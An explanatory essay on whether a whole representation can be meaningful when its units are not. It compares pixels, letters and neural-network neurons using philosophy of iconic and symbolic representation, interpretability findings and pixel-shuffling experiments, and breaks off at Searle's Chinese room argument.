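# Iconic representation: whether a whole can carry meaning when its individual units do not

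## What it means for a whole to have meaning when its parts do not

In an iconic representation, such as a map, photograph or line graph, the arrangement of the parts systematically mirrors the arrangement of the thing represented. If a cartographer moves the river on a map, for example, what the map shows changes. Symbolic representation instead uses discrete tokens, such as words and numerals, which have arbitrary forms and combine by rules. English speakers could have chosen a different word for rivers, and it would have worked just as well.

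Philosophers developed the distinction for pictures and language, but it is now also relevant to artificial neural networks. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers often cannot tell what any one of them means, even though the network can recognise faces or answer questions. Digital images are an obvious comparison, since a viewer learns almost nothing from one pixel but can see a face in an array of them. How good the comparison is depends on what we mean when we call a part meaningless, and we could mean at least four different things.

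### A pixel, a letter and a neuron

A unit is the smallest element of a representation or network that can vary separately, such as a pixel, a letter or an artificial neuron. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content. Content is what a representation is about, or how it presents that thing, and it can be right or wrong. On a weather map, the ink is the vehicle and rain over Wales is the content, and only the content can be mistaken.

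The neuroscientist von der Malsburg (2023), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*, imagines looking at a television screen through a hole in a sheet of paper. The viewer sees a few pixels and can describe them only as bright, dark or coloured. Without the paper, the viewer sees the same pixels as part of a surface or an object. Von der Malsburg thinks that neurons in the brain acquire meaning in a similar way, by joining a larger net of neurons that support one another's activity. For example, a cell that responds to the tip of a nose gets its meaning from its place in the net that responds to the face.

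A letter carries less meaning than a pixel. The philosopher Isaac (2017), in *Digital Images*, observes that a letter on its own usually has no linguistic content, whereas a single splash of printer's ink already has some pictorial content, namely a colour at a place. The smallest meaningful parts of language are morphemes, such as "dog" or the plural "-s", and letters are generally smaller units. For example, "color" and "colour" differ by one letter but have the same meaning.

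Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, discusses networks in which a pattern of activity over many units represents a concept, though no single unit has meaning on its own. The units resemble letters in this respect, but Chalmers also notes a difference. The letters of CHAIR function in language as a block, and another string would have served as well. Each unit in a network's pattern has its own effect on what the network does next, so swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" would stop the network from working properly. Chalmers uses the term "subsymbolic computation" for computation over elements finer than the ones that carry meaning.

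### What a layer of a network computes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the units of a network into input units, which receive the information, output units, which hold the result, and hidden units in between. Most modern networks stack their hidden units in layers. A unit in a typical layer takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

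h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are right. Suppose a unit reads the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the unit's activity is 0.7. If the two values swap, the sum is −0.7 and the activity is 0. The unit responds where brightness falls from left to right.

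An activation vector lists the activity of a set of units at one moment. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of that list, so one unit's contribution arrives mixed with those of the others. This mixing gives a reason to suspect that content lies in the pattern of activity, but it does not prove it, because training can also produce one weight so large, or so many weights near zero, that a later unit depends almost entirely on a single earlier one.

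Language models use a more elaborate layer, which *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes in two steps. The model keeps a running vector for each word of the text. First, self-attention passes information between the words. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), expands each word's vector into a larger set of units, applies the function f, shrinks the result back to the original size and adds it to the running vector. A "neuron" in a language model usually means one of the units in that larger set.

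### Four things that "uninterpretable" can mean

The strict claim is that a single unit has no content at all, just as the H in CHAIR has none. Anyone who believes this of neurons, and also believes that networks represent things, has to conclude that only groups of neurons have meaning. Chalmers wrote about single nodes in this way, but this was partly a point about design, since the modellers never intended a node to mean anything by itself. Whether the units of a trained network actually lack content is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as content.

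In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) survey the standards for representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. By the loosest standard, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. A person's heart rate, for example, represents their level of excitement. Almost every unit in a working network has content by that standard, because a unit whose activity never varied with the input would be of little use. The strict claim that the parts have no meaning therefore needs a more demanding notion of content, such as one that requires the rest of the system to use the state.

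A unit may instead have content that is merely thin. A pixel can represent "dark here", for example, and can be wrong. Whole pictures may also have thinner content than they seem to. Roth, in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who argued that the "skeletal" content of a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background is just a pattern of light and dark from some perspective. It identifies no object or property, and a viewer who knows about planets supplies the rest. Isaac uses the same term for whatever makes an image suitable for depicting one thing and not another, before captions and background knowledge are taken into account. One arrangement of coloured pixels might depict a generic scene from the Hundred Years' War, Henry V at Agincourt, or the actor Kenneth Branagh playing Henry V.

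Thin content differs from no content in a practical way. A list of every pixel's colour and position contains everything in the digital image, so a computer can rebuild the image from it. But the list is useless to someone who wants to know whose face the image shows.

A unit can also lack a definite meaning because it has too much content. Grindrod reports that a single neuron in a language model can rarely be matched with one concept, because its activity may bear on many seemingly unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Suppose that one neuron is active only for clowns and legal Latin, and a second only for clowns. Activity in the first neuron leaves both possibilities open, but the pair distinguishes them, with activities (1, 1) for clowns and (1, 0) for Latin. The first neuron still contributes information, since its activity rules out everything else.

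This differs from a dispute over how to describe one response. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, much like the two-pixel unit above. Such a cell might represent an edge in the image, a border between two objects, or a bit of texture. These are rival descriptions of a single pattern of response, and a better theory of content might let us choose between them, whereas clowns and legal Latin are separate topics under any theory.

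Finally, a unit may have one definite content for which people have no word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Chess players explain their games with shared terms such as "fork" and "pin", and the paper argues that people who want to understand AlphaZero should expect to coin more. Similarly, English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness, or for the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only with time.

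Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught language models new words for concepts such as flattery or incorrect answers, then had the models describe what the words meant. They checked the descriptions by putting them into a model's input and measuring whether they produced the relevant behaviour. Among the descriptions they found "machine-only synonyms", words that look unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on a model. So models group some things in ways that people do not. However, the finding concerns input words rather than single neurons, and people may be able to learn a grouping that surprises them at first.

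A researcher's failure to interpret a neuron is compatible with all four claims. Only the strict claim describes a meaningful whole made of meaningless parts. If the researcher only lacks a word for the meaning, the problem is unrelated to wholes and parts, and may arise as easily for one unit as for a thousand.

### Three uses of "iconic"

The word "iconic" causes similar confusion. Language fits the description of meaningful wholes built out of meaningless units better than pictures do, since a few dozen letters or speech sounds make up many thousands of words. It is therefore odd to call every such whole "iconic", though the example of the pixel array makes that tempting.

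The word "icon" can also mean a picture whose parts represent parts of its subject. The left half of a portrait, for example, shows half of a face. *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (2023), a comment on Piotr Kozak's book *Thinking in Images*, quotes a strong version of this idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which the parts of a picture are pictures of parts of the thing. A looser version, called the Parts Principle, requires only that parts of the icon represent parts of what the whole represents.

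Philosophers also call a state iconic when it resembles its object in structure. *Compositionality in Visual Representations and the Hardwiring of Our Visual System* (2025) traces this idea from older accounts, which required physical likeness, to recent ones, most of which require a mapping that preserves relations. A row of matches can represent a column of tanks if their spacing corresponds to that of the tanks, even though a match looks nothing like a tank.

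The paper also requires that the individual representation itself have the structure. Taken together, the readings of a digital thermometer keep the order of the temperatures, but nothing in the form of a single reading mirrors the temperature it stands for, so the paper does not count the reading as iconic. The same condition applies to language models. Grindrod notes that these models place words with similar meanings close together in a space of many dimensions, and that in the simpler word models the individual dimensions have no readable meaning. This likeness holds between a whole collection of vectors and a whole collection of meanings, so it does not show that any one vector is an icon.

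The Parts Principle, which holds that every part of a picture represents a part of its subject, is hard to reconcile with meaningless units. Under the principle, cutting up a picture yields smaller and smaller representations and never a piece without content, so if the picture does consist of meaningless units, the principle must fail at some scale. Isaac thinks it does fail, at a scale that depends on how people use the image. Two prints from the same negative have the same content even though their silver particles lie in slightly different places, so the particles cannot each represent a particular bit of the scene. But each particle is still dark or light, so unlike the H in CHAIR, it has a thin content, though one that no longer matters to the whole.

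Networks may represent things in a way that is neither language-like nor iconic. Roth says Haugeland's larger aim was to ask whether distributed representation is a separate kind from these two. In distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items.

### Reading a network neuron by neuron

Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms how a network arrives at its outputs. The simplest method would be to record what each neuron responds to. If only wholes have content, that method must fail, even with unlimited patience and computing power. It could still partly work if the units are uninterpretable for other reasons. If each unit's content is thin, an inventory would be accurate but tell the researcher little, much like the list of pixels. If neurons are polysemantic, the researcher needs a better choice of units, and if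 there are no words for what the units represent, a larger vocabulary.

Recent results count against the strict claim as a general rule for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that matter together across ten million prompts. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel.

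On prompts ending in "an", removing the group of six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the model's normal predictions. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

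Even so, the job depends more on the group than on any one of its six members. Removing one does almost no harm, and Shilov and colleagues compare the arrangement to redundant voting. A word may also stay legible after losing a letter, but its letters, unlike redundant votes, do not all contribute the same thing.

This kind of reading worked for only a small share of new prompts. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of them, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. The other prompts may involve computations spread over many more neurons, or small groups that the search missed.

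## How a picture carries content through its parts and their arrangement

If someone cuts the ears out of a photograph of a cat, the piece is a photograph of the cat's ears. But the "w" in "Antwerp" does not represent any part of the city. Maley (2023), in *Icons, Magnitudes, and Their Parts*, uses these examples to illustrate the Parts Principle. Clarke (2021), in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, includes in the principle the condition that relations between parts of the icon represent relations between parts of the subject. For example, the ears are above the nose in the photograph, which represents them as above the nose on the cat.

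Clarke uses a seminar seating plan to distinguish this minimal principle from Fodor's stronger version, in which the parts must themselves be pictures. The names on the plan represent the students, and their positions on the paper mirror the students' positions in the room, so the plan satisfies the minimal principle. It fails Fodor's version because the name "Mariam" is not a picture of Mariam, and half of the name does not represent half of her.

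### Cutting up pictures and sentences

Only some ways of dividing a sentence give meaningful parts. *Depiction and Composition* quotes Fodor's example "John loves Mary", which has "loves Mary" as a constituent but not "John loves". A sentence therefore has a canonical decomposition, one privileged way of dividing it into the parts that contribute to its meaning. Fodor denied that pictures have one. People can cut a picture into halves, strips or jigsaw pieces, and in his view no piece is more of a real part than any other. Even a 64-pixel picture contains about 18 billion billion sets of pixels (2⁶⁴ − 1).

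Balog (2009), in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*, discusses Fodor's remark that a photograph of three giraffes also shows a family of giraffes, and an odd number of Granny's favourite creatures. A person needs the concept of a giraffe to represent the scene with the phrase "three giraffes", but a camera needs no concepts to photograph it. The picture contains the information that there are three giraffes, along with much else, and the viewer has to divide the scene into animals.

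Clarke also discusses the Holism Principle, according to which each meaningful part of an icon encodes several properties at once. Quilty-Dunn's example in *Perceptual Pluralism* is a photograph of Bob Dylan in a checkered shirt. The part that shows the left side of the collar also shows its shape, texture and shade. The word "checkered" conveys only the pattern, not the shirt's shape or position in the scene.

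Philosophers who accept Fodor's strong version of the Parts Principle expect holism to follow from it, because a patch of colour in a picture must have some shape and size. Holism does not follow from the minimal version, because a map could carry the label "red here" without showing how large the red thing is.

### What a single pixel represents

Fodor did not apply his principle to the molecules in a photograph's paper. Citing him, Quilty-Dunn accepts that pieces below some size represent nothing, and infers that icons have primitive parts, which have content but no meaningful parts of their own. In some photographs these may be the pixels, each of which represents the colour of one part of the scene.

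On this account, a pixel satisfies the Holism Principle in a small way, since it encodes colour and position together. It is not a picture, because it has no parts that represent parts of anything. Its colour would be the same in any surroundings, but it has a place in the scene only because it has a place in the grid.

Balog makes a similar point about paintings. The bit of canvas that represents Judas's eyes in *The Last Supper* might represent the markings on a snake in another painting, so Balog doubts that anyone could work out what a picture represents from its parts, as we do with sentences. But we can work out the thin content of a digital image from the list of pixels. Balog's doubt is more convincing for richer content such as eyes, since a dark pixel represents part of an eye only in a picture of an eye.

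Maley's account helps to explain why the cutting stops at the pixel. Maley calls a representation analog when some property of it rises or falls in step with the quantity it represents. In a mercury thermometer, let P be the height of the column and Q the temperature. For any two heights that differ by at least the resolution of the instrument,

P₁ < P₂ implies Q₁ < Q₂.

A greyscale photograph preserves three orders of this kind: lighter and darker, above and below, and left and right.

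Whether an analog representation also satisfies the Parts Principle depends on the magnitudes involved. Extensive magnitudes, such as length and mass, have parts that add up. A length of 67 mm, for example, consists of lengths of 33 mm and 34 mm. Intensive magnitudes, such as temperature and colour, have no such parts, so 20 °C does not contain 15 °C and 5 °C. Maley argues that the principle holds only when one extensive magnitude represents another. It fails for the thermometer because the temperature that the column represents has no parts. It also fails when a neuron's firing rate represents the weight on a muscle, because a rate of 17 spikes a second is not part of a rate of 50.

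A photograph's height and width are extensive, so cutting it up produces parts that represent parts of the scene. Its colours are intensive, so splitting it into red, green and blue versions produces three images of the whole scene, none of which is a part in the sense the principle requires. A single pixel can't be cut into smaller regions, and its colour has no parts. Similarly, an artificial neuron with an activity of 0.7 might represent how much of something is present, but the number 0.7 has no parts that could represent parts of that thing.

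Maley thinks philosophers have overstated the importance of the principle. If a 70 mm column represents 70 °C, 10 mm of it does not represent part of the temperature, but we still know what 10 mm means, because the column would rise that far if the day became 10 °C warmer. Voltage is also hard to classify. Voltages add up across components in series but not in parallel, so whether 2 volts behaves like a part of 5 volts depends on the circuit.

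### The case for privileged parts

Kozak argues that images do have a canonical decomposition. According to the commentary *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition*, he begins by denying that every piece of an image represents something. In the commentary's example, an arbitrary scrap of a portrait of Saint Augustine may contain nothing a viewer can identify, much as "s sent" is a useless piece of "This sentence is meaningful".

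Kozak then proposes that an image provides rules for constructing its subject and constant features that let a viewer recognise it. The basic parts are whichever properties the viewer needs to identify the subject, so they vary with context and are not fixed in advance as lines or dots. The commentary accepts the conclusion but bases the privileged parts on human psychology, arguing that a good way to divide a picture follows how our vision separates and recognises objects.

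Fodor and Kozak may be talking about different kinds of content. A scrap of the portrait's background still shows which colours are where, which is enough for Fodor, but it fails Kozak's test because nobody can tell what it is a picture of.

*Depiction and Composition* argues that pictures are compositional in the same sense as sentences. Its simplest example is a chess diagram, whose meaning depends on two colours, six kinds of figurine and 64 squares. For maps, it discusses a theory by Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi that treats all the regions of one colour as a unit. The blue on a world map then amounts to a claim that the blue regions are covered by ocean and the others are not, and the map is true if the claims for all its colours are true. The theory is convincing for maps but harder to extend to photographs, where no legend assigns blue a single meaning.

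Lande, in *Pictorial syntax*, rejects the common assumption that images lack privileged parts, while Hopkins (2023), in *Design & Syntax in Pictures*, argues that the features of pictures do not contribute to content systematically enough to count as a syntax. Digital images do have one privileged division, into pixels, because the file stores values pixel by pixel. But this divides the scene by location and does not separate a face from the wall behind it.

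### Colour and shape in early human vision

Many philosophers and psychologists believe that the early stages of human vision use icons, because these stages process a whole scene at once, before attention settles on particular objects. Clarke agrees that early vision is iconic in some sense, but argues that experiments count against the Holism Principle.

In a disjunctive search, people look for an item that differs from all the others in one feature, such as a red shape among green ones. They find it about as quickly among thirty items as among three. Icons would explain this, since a photograph of many cats takes no longer to develop than a photograph of one. In a conjunctive search, only a combination of features distinguishes the target, such as a grey horizontal line among lines that are grey or horizontal but not both. People then become slower and make more mistakes as the display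 grows. If early vision encoded colour and orientation together, the combination should stand out as readily as a single colour does.

People also make errors that holism does not predict. The psychologists Treisman and Schmidt showed people three coloured letters for about a fifth of a second while preventing them from attending to the letters directly. They often reported a wrong combination, such as a blue O when the blue letter was a T. They reported colours that were not in the display much less often, so they had apparently registered the right colours and shapes but paired them wrongly. In a related experiment, people combined S shapes with the edges of triangles and saw dollar signs.

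Clarke proposes instead that early vision uses a set of analogue maps, one for each type of feature. The nodes of a map correspond to places in the scene, and each node works like a small thermometer, its state rising and falling with a feature such as the brightness at its place. Searching for one feature needs only one map, but searching for a combination requires the visual system to put two maps together, which takes extra resources and can produce errors. People mix up the features of nearby items more often than those of distant ones, as we would expect if the maps preserve layout.

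Earlier accounts also used feature maps, but their nodes only signal whether a feature is present. Clarke prefers graded nodes because an odd item stands out only if it differs enough from its neighbours. Also, in some searches a bright item stands out among dim ones, but not vice versa. This makes sense if a later process finds the most active node.

Defenders of holism could reply that icons only tend to encode features together. Clarke answers that early vision was supposed to be the model case of a mental icon, so a principle that fails there does not usefully describe mental icons. The results do not affect printed photographs, where a patch of colour still needs a shape. But image networks usually receive a colour picture as three separate arrays of red, green and blue values, which are more like Clarke's maps than like a print.

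### Shuffling the pixels of a small picture

Suppose a black-and-white picture of the letter L has eight rows of eight pixels, with positions numbered row by row from 1 at the top left to 64 at the bottom right. The pixel at each position n then moves to the position given by the remainder after dividing 23n by 65. For example, the pixel at position 10 moves to position 35, because 230 = 3 × 65 + 35.

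```
   original            shuffled

. . . . . . . .     . # # . . . # .
. # . . . . . .     . . . . # . . .
. # . . . . . .     . . . . . . . #
. # . . . . . .     . # . . . . . .
. # . . . . . .     . . # . . . . .
. # . . . . . .     . . . . # . . .
. # # # # # . .     # . . . . . . #
. . . . . . . .     . . . . . . . .
```

The shuffle loses no information, because every position receives exactly one pixel and repeating the procedure with 17 in place of 23 puts them all back. It preserves the order of light and dark, since black pixels stay black, but not the spatial orders. No two pixels that touched in the original, even at a corner, touch in the shuffled version.

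People can no longer read the letter. The same happens with photographs. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) notes that shuffled images contain the same information as natural ones, though people cannot see the structure.

In a fully connected network, however, every first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, so shuffling the pixels need not make the pictures harder to learn. If we take a unit whose 64 weights suit the original pictures and move each weight to its pixel's new position, the weighted sum contains the same 64 products in a different order, and the unit's activity is unchanged. So for every network that recognises the original pictures, there is another that recognises the shuffled ones equally well. Training is just as likely to find it, provided that training starts from random weights and treats all pixels alike. A network already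 trained on ordinary pictures would usually fail on the shuffled ones, because its weights are still in the old places.

Convolutional networks instead apply one small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture. A three-by-three filter has nine weights and fits into the eight-by-eight grid in 36 positions, giving 36 outputs. A fully connected layer would need 2,304 weights to produce as many. Reusing the same weights usually does little harm, because an edge looks much the same wherever it occurs. But after this shuffle, the filter never covers two pixels that used to touch, so it cannot respond to the edge between them. Later layers can combine pixels from further apart, but they have to make up for what the first layer misses.

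*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports that a convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on normal handwritten digits. As expected, it learned later and scored lower when the same shuffle was applied to every image. A network made of only its fully connected layers did better than the full network on the shuffled digits throughout training.

*Position* (2025), a paper on measures of how well networks generalise, gives error rates for a deep convolutional network trained on 10,000 digits. The error rose from 2.2% to 6.0% when the same shuffle was applied to every image, and to 46% with a new random shuffle for each image. Unlike a fixed shuffle, a new one each time destroys information, because a position no longer stands for the same place from one image to the next. All that remains of the L is its total of ten black pixels. The network still did better than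 guessing, which would give an error of about 90%, presumably because some digits use more ink than others.

*MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a network that depends on layout in a different way. It divides a photograph into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. When the researchers rearranged the patches, and rearranged the pixels inside every patch in the same way, the network's accuracy did not change, but a convolutional network's fell sharply. Shuffling pixels across the whole image lowered accuracy by about 45% for the first network and about 75% for the convolutional one.

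*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) found that shuffling a whole image also harms transformers that process images in patches. Giving the transformer each pixel as a separate input removed the built-in grouping of neighbours without such harm. The researchers suggest that shuffling does more damage because these networks reuse the same weights at different locations, and shuffling makes the same pattern look different from one location to another.

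### Format depends on the reader

A person cannot read the shuffled L, and a convolutional network has difficulty with it, but a fully connected network can use it as well as the original. So it is hard to say whether the array is iconic without saying what will use it. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo defend an account of format that explains why. Their account covers only the internal states of brains and artificial systems, not pictures on paper.

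In Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo's account, the format of a representation is the set of limits on how a system can transform it. Inner constraints limit the values a vehicle can take, and outer constraints limit how the value of one vehicle affects the values of others. They compare this to classifying action figures by which limbs move, what positions each limb can take, and whether moving one leg also moves the other. Only differences that matter to the computation count. For example, a computer's voltages vary continuously, but later circuits respond only to whether a voltage falls in the range for 0 or the range for 1.

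The account implies that the original L and the shuffled L have the same format in a fully connected network, because an input's position in the list does not affect what the network can do with it. In a convolutional network, position matters, so only the original has a layout the network can use. The account also explains why one format can suit a task better than another that holds the same information, since it may let a system reach the answer in fewer steps or in steps that take less computation.

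A researcher cannot tell whether a network's internal state is iconic just by displaying it as an image. One layer might look like a recognisable picture even if later stages of the network ignore its layout. A list of numbers that looks random might still preserve the spatial structure of a scene, in relations that the display does not show.

One example from the brain is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is at a particular location. Researchers often describe place cells as part of a "cognitive map", but neighbouring cells do not represent neighbouring locations. The spatial structure lies in the pattern of activity, because cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo think the comparison with maps is misleading for other reasons too, since the connections between the cells are probabilistic and the same system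 seems to help with non-spatial tasks.

### Two codes for the length of a line

In *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995) tested how much an iconic input helps a small network sort lines of twelve lengths into short (1 to 4), medium (5 to 8) and long (9 to 12). In a place code, each length has its own input unit, so a line of length 4 is 000100000000. In a thermometer code, a longer line switches on more units, so the same line is 111100000000.

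Harnad and colleagues considered the thermometer code more iconic because it keeps some of the structure a real line would have when projected onto the retina. It also satisfies the Parts Principle, since each active unit can represent one segment of the line. The codes differ in which lines they represent as similar. Under the place code, any two lines differ in exactly two units, so line 4 is as different from line 5 as from line 12. Under the thermometer code, lines i and j differ in |i − j| units, so line 4 differs from line 5 in one unit and from line 12 in eight.

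The researchers also tried coarse versions, in which activity spills over into neighbouring units, and versions that sharpen the boundaries between units, for six codes in all. Each network first learned to reproduce its input, then also to name the category. Under all six codes, learning the categories moved the hidden activation vectors for lines in the same category closer together and those for lines in different categories farther apart. This grouping is therefore not evidence that a network's input is iconic.

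The researchers taught networks the categories using only the lines at the ends of each range (1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 12). A network with a coarse thermometer code then sorted the remaining lines correctly, but one with a plain place code did not. In the place code, the input unit for line 2 is off for every other line, so training on those lines does not change the weights from that unit. In a plain thermometer code, units 2, 3 and 4 are all off for line 1 and all on for every other line in the training set. Training changes their weights by equal amounts, so its effect on line 2 falls between its effects on lines 1 and 4. Because the successful code was also coarse, the comparison changes two properties at once, and Harnad and colleagues credit both.

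The thermometer code keeps its advantage however its units are laid out. If we shuffled all twelve units the same way for every line, lines i and j would still differ in |i − j| units. The code's order lies in which units are active together, and a fully connected network can use that. A place code has an order only in the positions of its units, which such a network is not sensitive to.

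## Symbols, and computation below the level of meaning

In the place code for line lengths, any input unit could represent any length equally well. The network would have learned just as well if the units for lengths 4 and 11 were swapped before training. The units are arbitrary labels, and symbolic representation relies on such labels and rules for combining them.

### Tokens that designate and combine

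Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), gives a classic account of symbols. It defines a symbol as a physical pattern that can be a component of a larger structure, called an expression. A symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, copy, change and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, a seat number in an airline's booking program designates a seat because the program can use the number to check whether the seat is free.

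A single symbol can designate anything, but what a complex expression designates depends on its symbols and how they are related. Chalmers gives an example in LISP, a programming language whose basic symbols are called atoms. A programmer might describe a circus as

(CIRCUS (NUMBER-OF-PERFORMERS 23) (ELEPHANT CLYDE) (LOCATION BIG-TOP)).

If the programmer replaced ELEPHANT with an unused name throughout the program, it would work as before. But if the programmer swapped CLYDE and BIG-TOP, the expression would describe an elephant called Big-Top and a circus held at Clyde.

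Newell and Simon proposed that a system of this kind has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant this as an empirical hypothesis that evidence could refute. If it is true, any intelligent system, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system.

The atom ELEPHANT is a meaningful whole made of meaningless letters, so having meaningless units does not make a representation iconic. Iconic representations, such as pictures, differ from symbols like ELEPHANT because the arrangement of their parts affects their meaning in a predictable way. Swapping the first and last letters of "dog" changes its meaning, but no rule connects the swap with the difference between dogs and gods, and the same swap turns "cat" into nonsense.

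### Computing on items finer than meanings

Chalmers classifies systems by comparing their computational tokens, the smallest items they manipulate, with their representations, the items we interpret as having meaning. In a symbolic system, these are the same items. A LISP program, for example, manipulates the atom ELEPHANT, which also represents elephants. In a subsymbolic system, the computational tokens are smaller than the representations. A typical network computes with single units and connections but represents an elephant with a pattern over many units.

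This distinction does not depend on the hardware. Most networks run as programs on ordinary computers, and a network can itself be symbolic. Localist networks, for example, give every concept its own unit. Chalmers counts them as symbolic because the same unit both enters the computation and represents the concept.

Suppose a network represents four animals with two units, and two later units use the activity of the first two to compute whether the animal is large and whether it is domestic. Each later unit is active if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero.

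| Animal | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Large? (unit 1 + unit 2 − 2) | Domestic? (unit 1 − unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Horse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Mouse | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither unit indicates size on its own. Unit 1 has the same activity for elephants and dogs, and unit 2 has the same activity for horses and mice.

Chalmers adds that changing the weights to compensate for swapping two patterns would interfere with the other representations. We can prove this for our example. Suppose elephants now have the pattern (0, 1) and mice have (1, 2). The "large" unit must be active for elephants (0, 1) and horses (2, 1) but not for mice (1, 2) and dogs (1, 0). Each pair of patterns adds up to (2, 2), so for any weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the unit's sums for the two large animals total 2w₁ + 2w₂ + 2b, as do its sums for the two small animals.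 That total would have to be positive for the large animals and zero or less for the small ones, which is impossible.

In a localist network with four units, swapping the units for elephants and mice doesn't change the network's answers, as long as each concept's weights move with it. The units are as arbitrary as LISP atoms.

But arbitrariness comes in degrees. If a network has at least as many units as concepts, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights can make up for any exchange, but the network may still lose its ability to handle new cases. With the original code, the network would classify a rhinoceros with the pattern (1, 1.9) as large and not domestic without any training on rhinoceroses, because the pattern is close to the elephant's. Chalmers considers such generalisation one of the main advantages of subsymbolic systems. A localist network would need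 a new unit for the rhinoceros, and at first that unit's weights would contain no information about the animal's size.

The brain also seems to use codes whose form reflects meaning, unlike the spelling of most nouns. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) reviews brain scans of people reading nouns. The activity for "celery" is more like the activity for "tomato" than that for "airplane", and the activity for a concept is very similar whether people see an English word, a Portuguese word or a picture. One model predicted the scan for a noun from how often the noun occurs near each of 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "run". Given two new nouns and their scans, it matched them correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

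Brain activity reflects the form of a written word only briefly. Researchers can tell how long a word is from brain activity 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appears, but by 300 milliseconds they no longer can. Information about meaning, such as whether the word describes a living thing, begins to appear after 150 to 200 milliseconds and builds up gradually. Silver and Mitchell propose that symbols are mainly tools for communicating with others and with ourselves, and that thinking itself is subsymbolic. The scans only partly support this. Each point in a scan combines the activity of a great many neurons, so the scans cannot show whether single neurons have meanings.

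### Letters, bits and causal roles

A computer stores the atom ELEPHANT as a string of bits, none of which has anything to do with elephants on its own, so someone might object that LISP programs also compute below the level of meaning. Chalmers replies that the bits always enter the computation as a block, like the letters of CHAIR, whereas each unit in a distributed pattern has its own effect. In the animal network, for example, raising the activity of unit 1 raises the sums for both "large" and "domestic".

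If a fine-grained computation merely carries out a coarser one, Chalmers thinks we should describe the system at the coarser level. A system is therefore truly subsymbolic only if nobody could redescribe it as symbolic. We cannot check this from a network's wiring alone, because the network might learn to treat some patterns as blocks. It is also unclear how separate the units' effects must be. For example, the six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a vowel matter mainly as a group.

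Chalmers's reply also works better for names than for numbers. A computer can store the number of performers in the circus, 23, as 10111, or 16 + 4 + 2 + 1. An adding circuit handles each bit separately, and replacing the bits arbitrarily would make its sums wrong. But each bit also has a meaning, and the leftmost stands for 16. So an element can have both its own causal role and a meaning, and a network unit's separate effect on the next layer does not prove that the unit lacks content.

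Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, would call the units of a network symbols too. He defines a symbol as anything that contains no smaller symbols and is distinct from other symbols, whether or not it designates something. The units in a network's hidden layers are then symbols that designate no object, each with its activity attached as a number. Rosenbloom's disagreement with Chalmers is largely about the word "symbol", since both think that patterns can represent things when their units do not. The wider definition allows Rosenbloom to count the success of neural networks as evidence that intelligence requires symbols, but the claim is then much weaker than Newell and Simon's, because almost all computing systems would qualify as symbol systems.

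### Searle's argument from syntax

The philosopher John Searle argued that no program could produce understanding merely by manipulating symbols. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches shapes according to the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but still does not understand a word. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, puts the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

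1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic: their rules apply to symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

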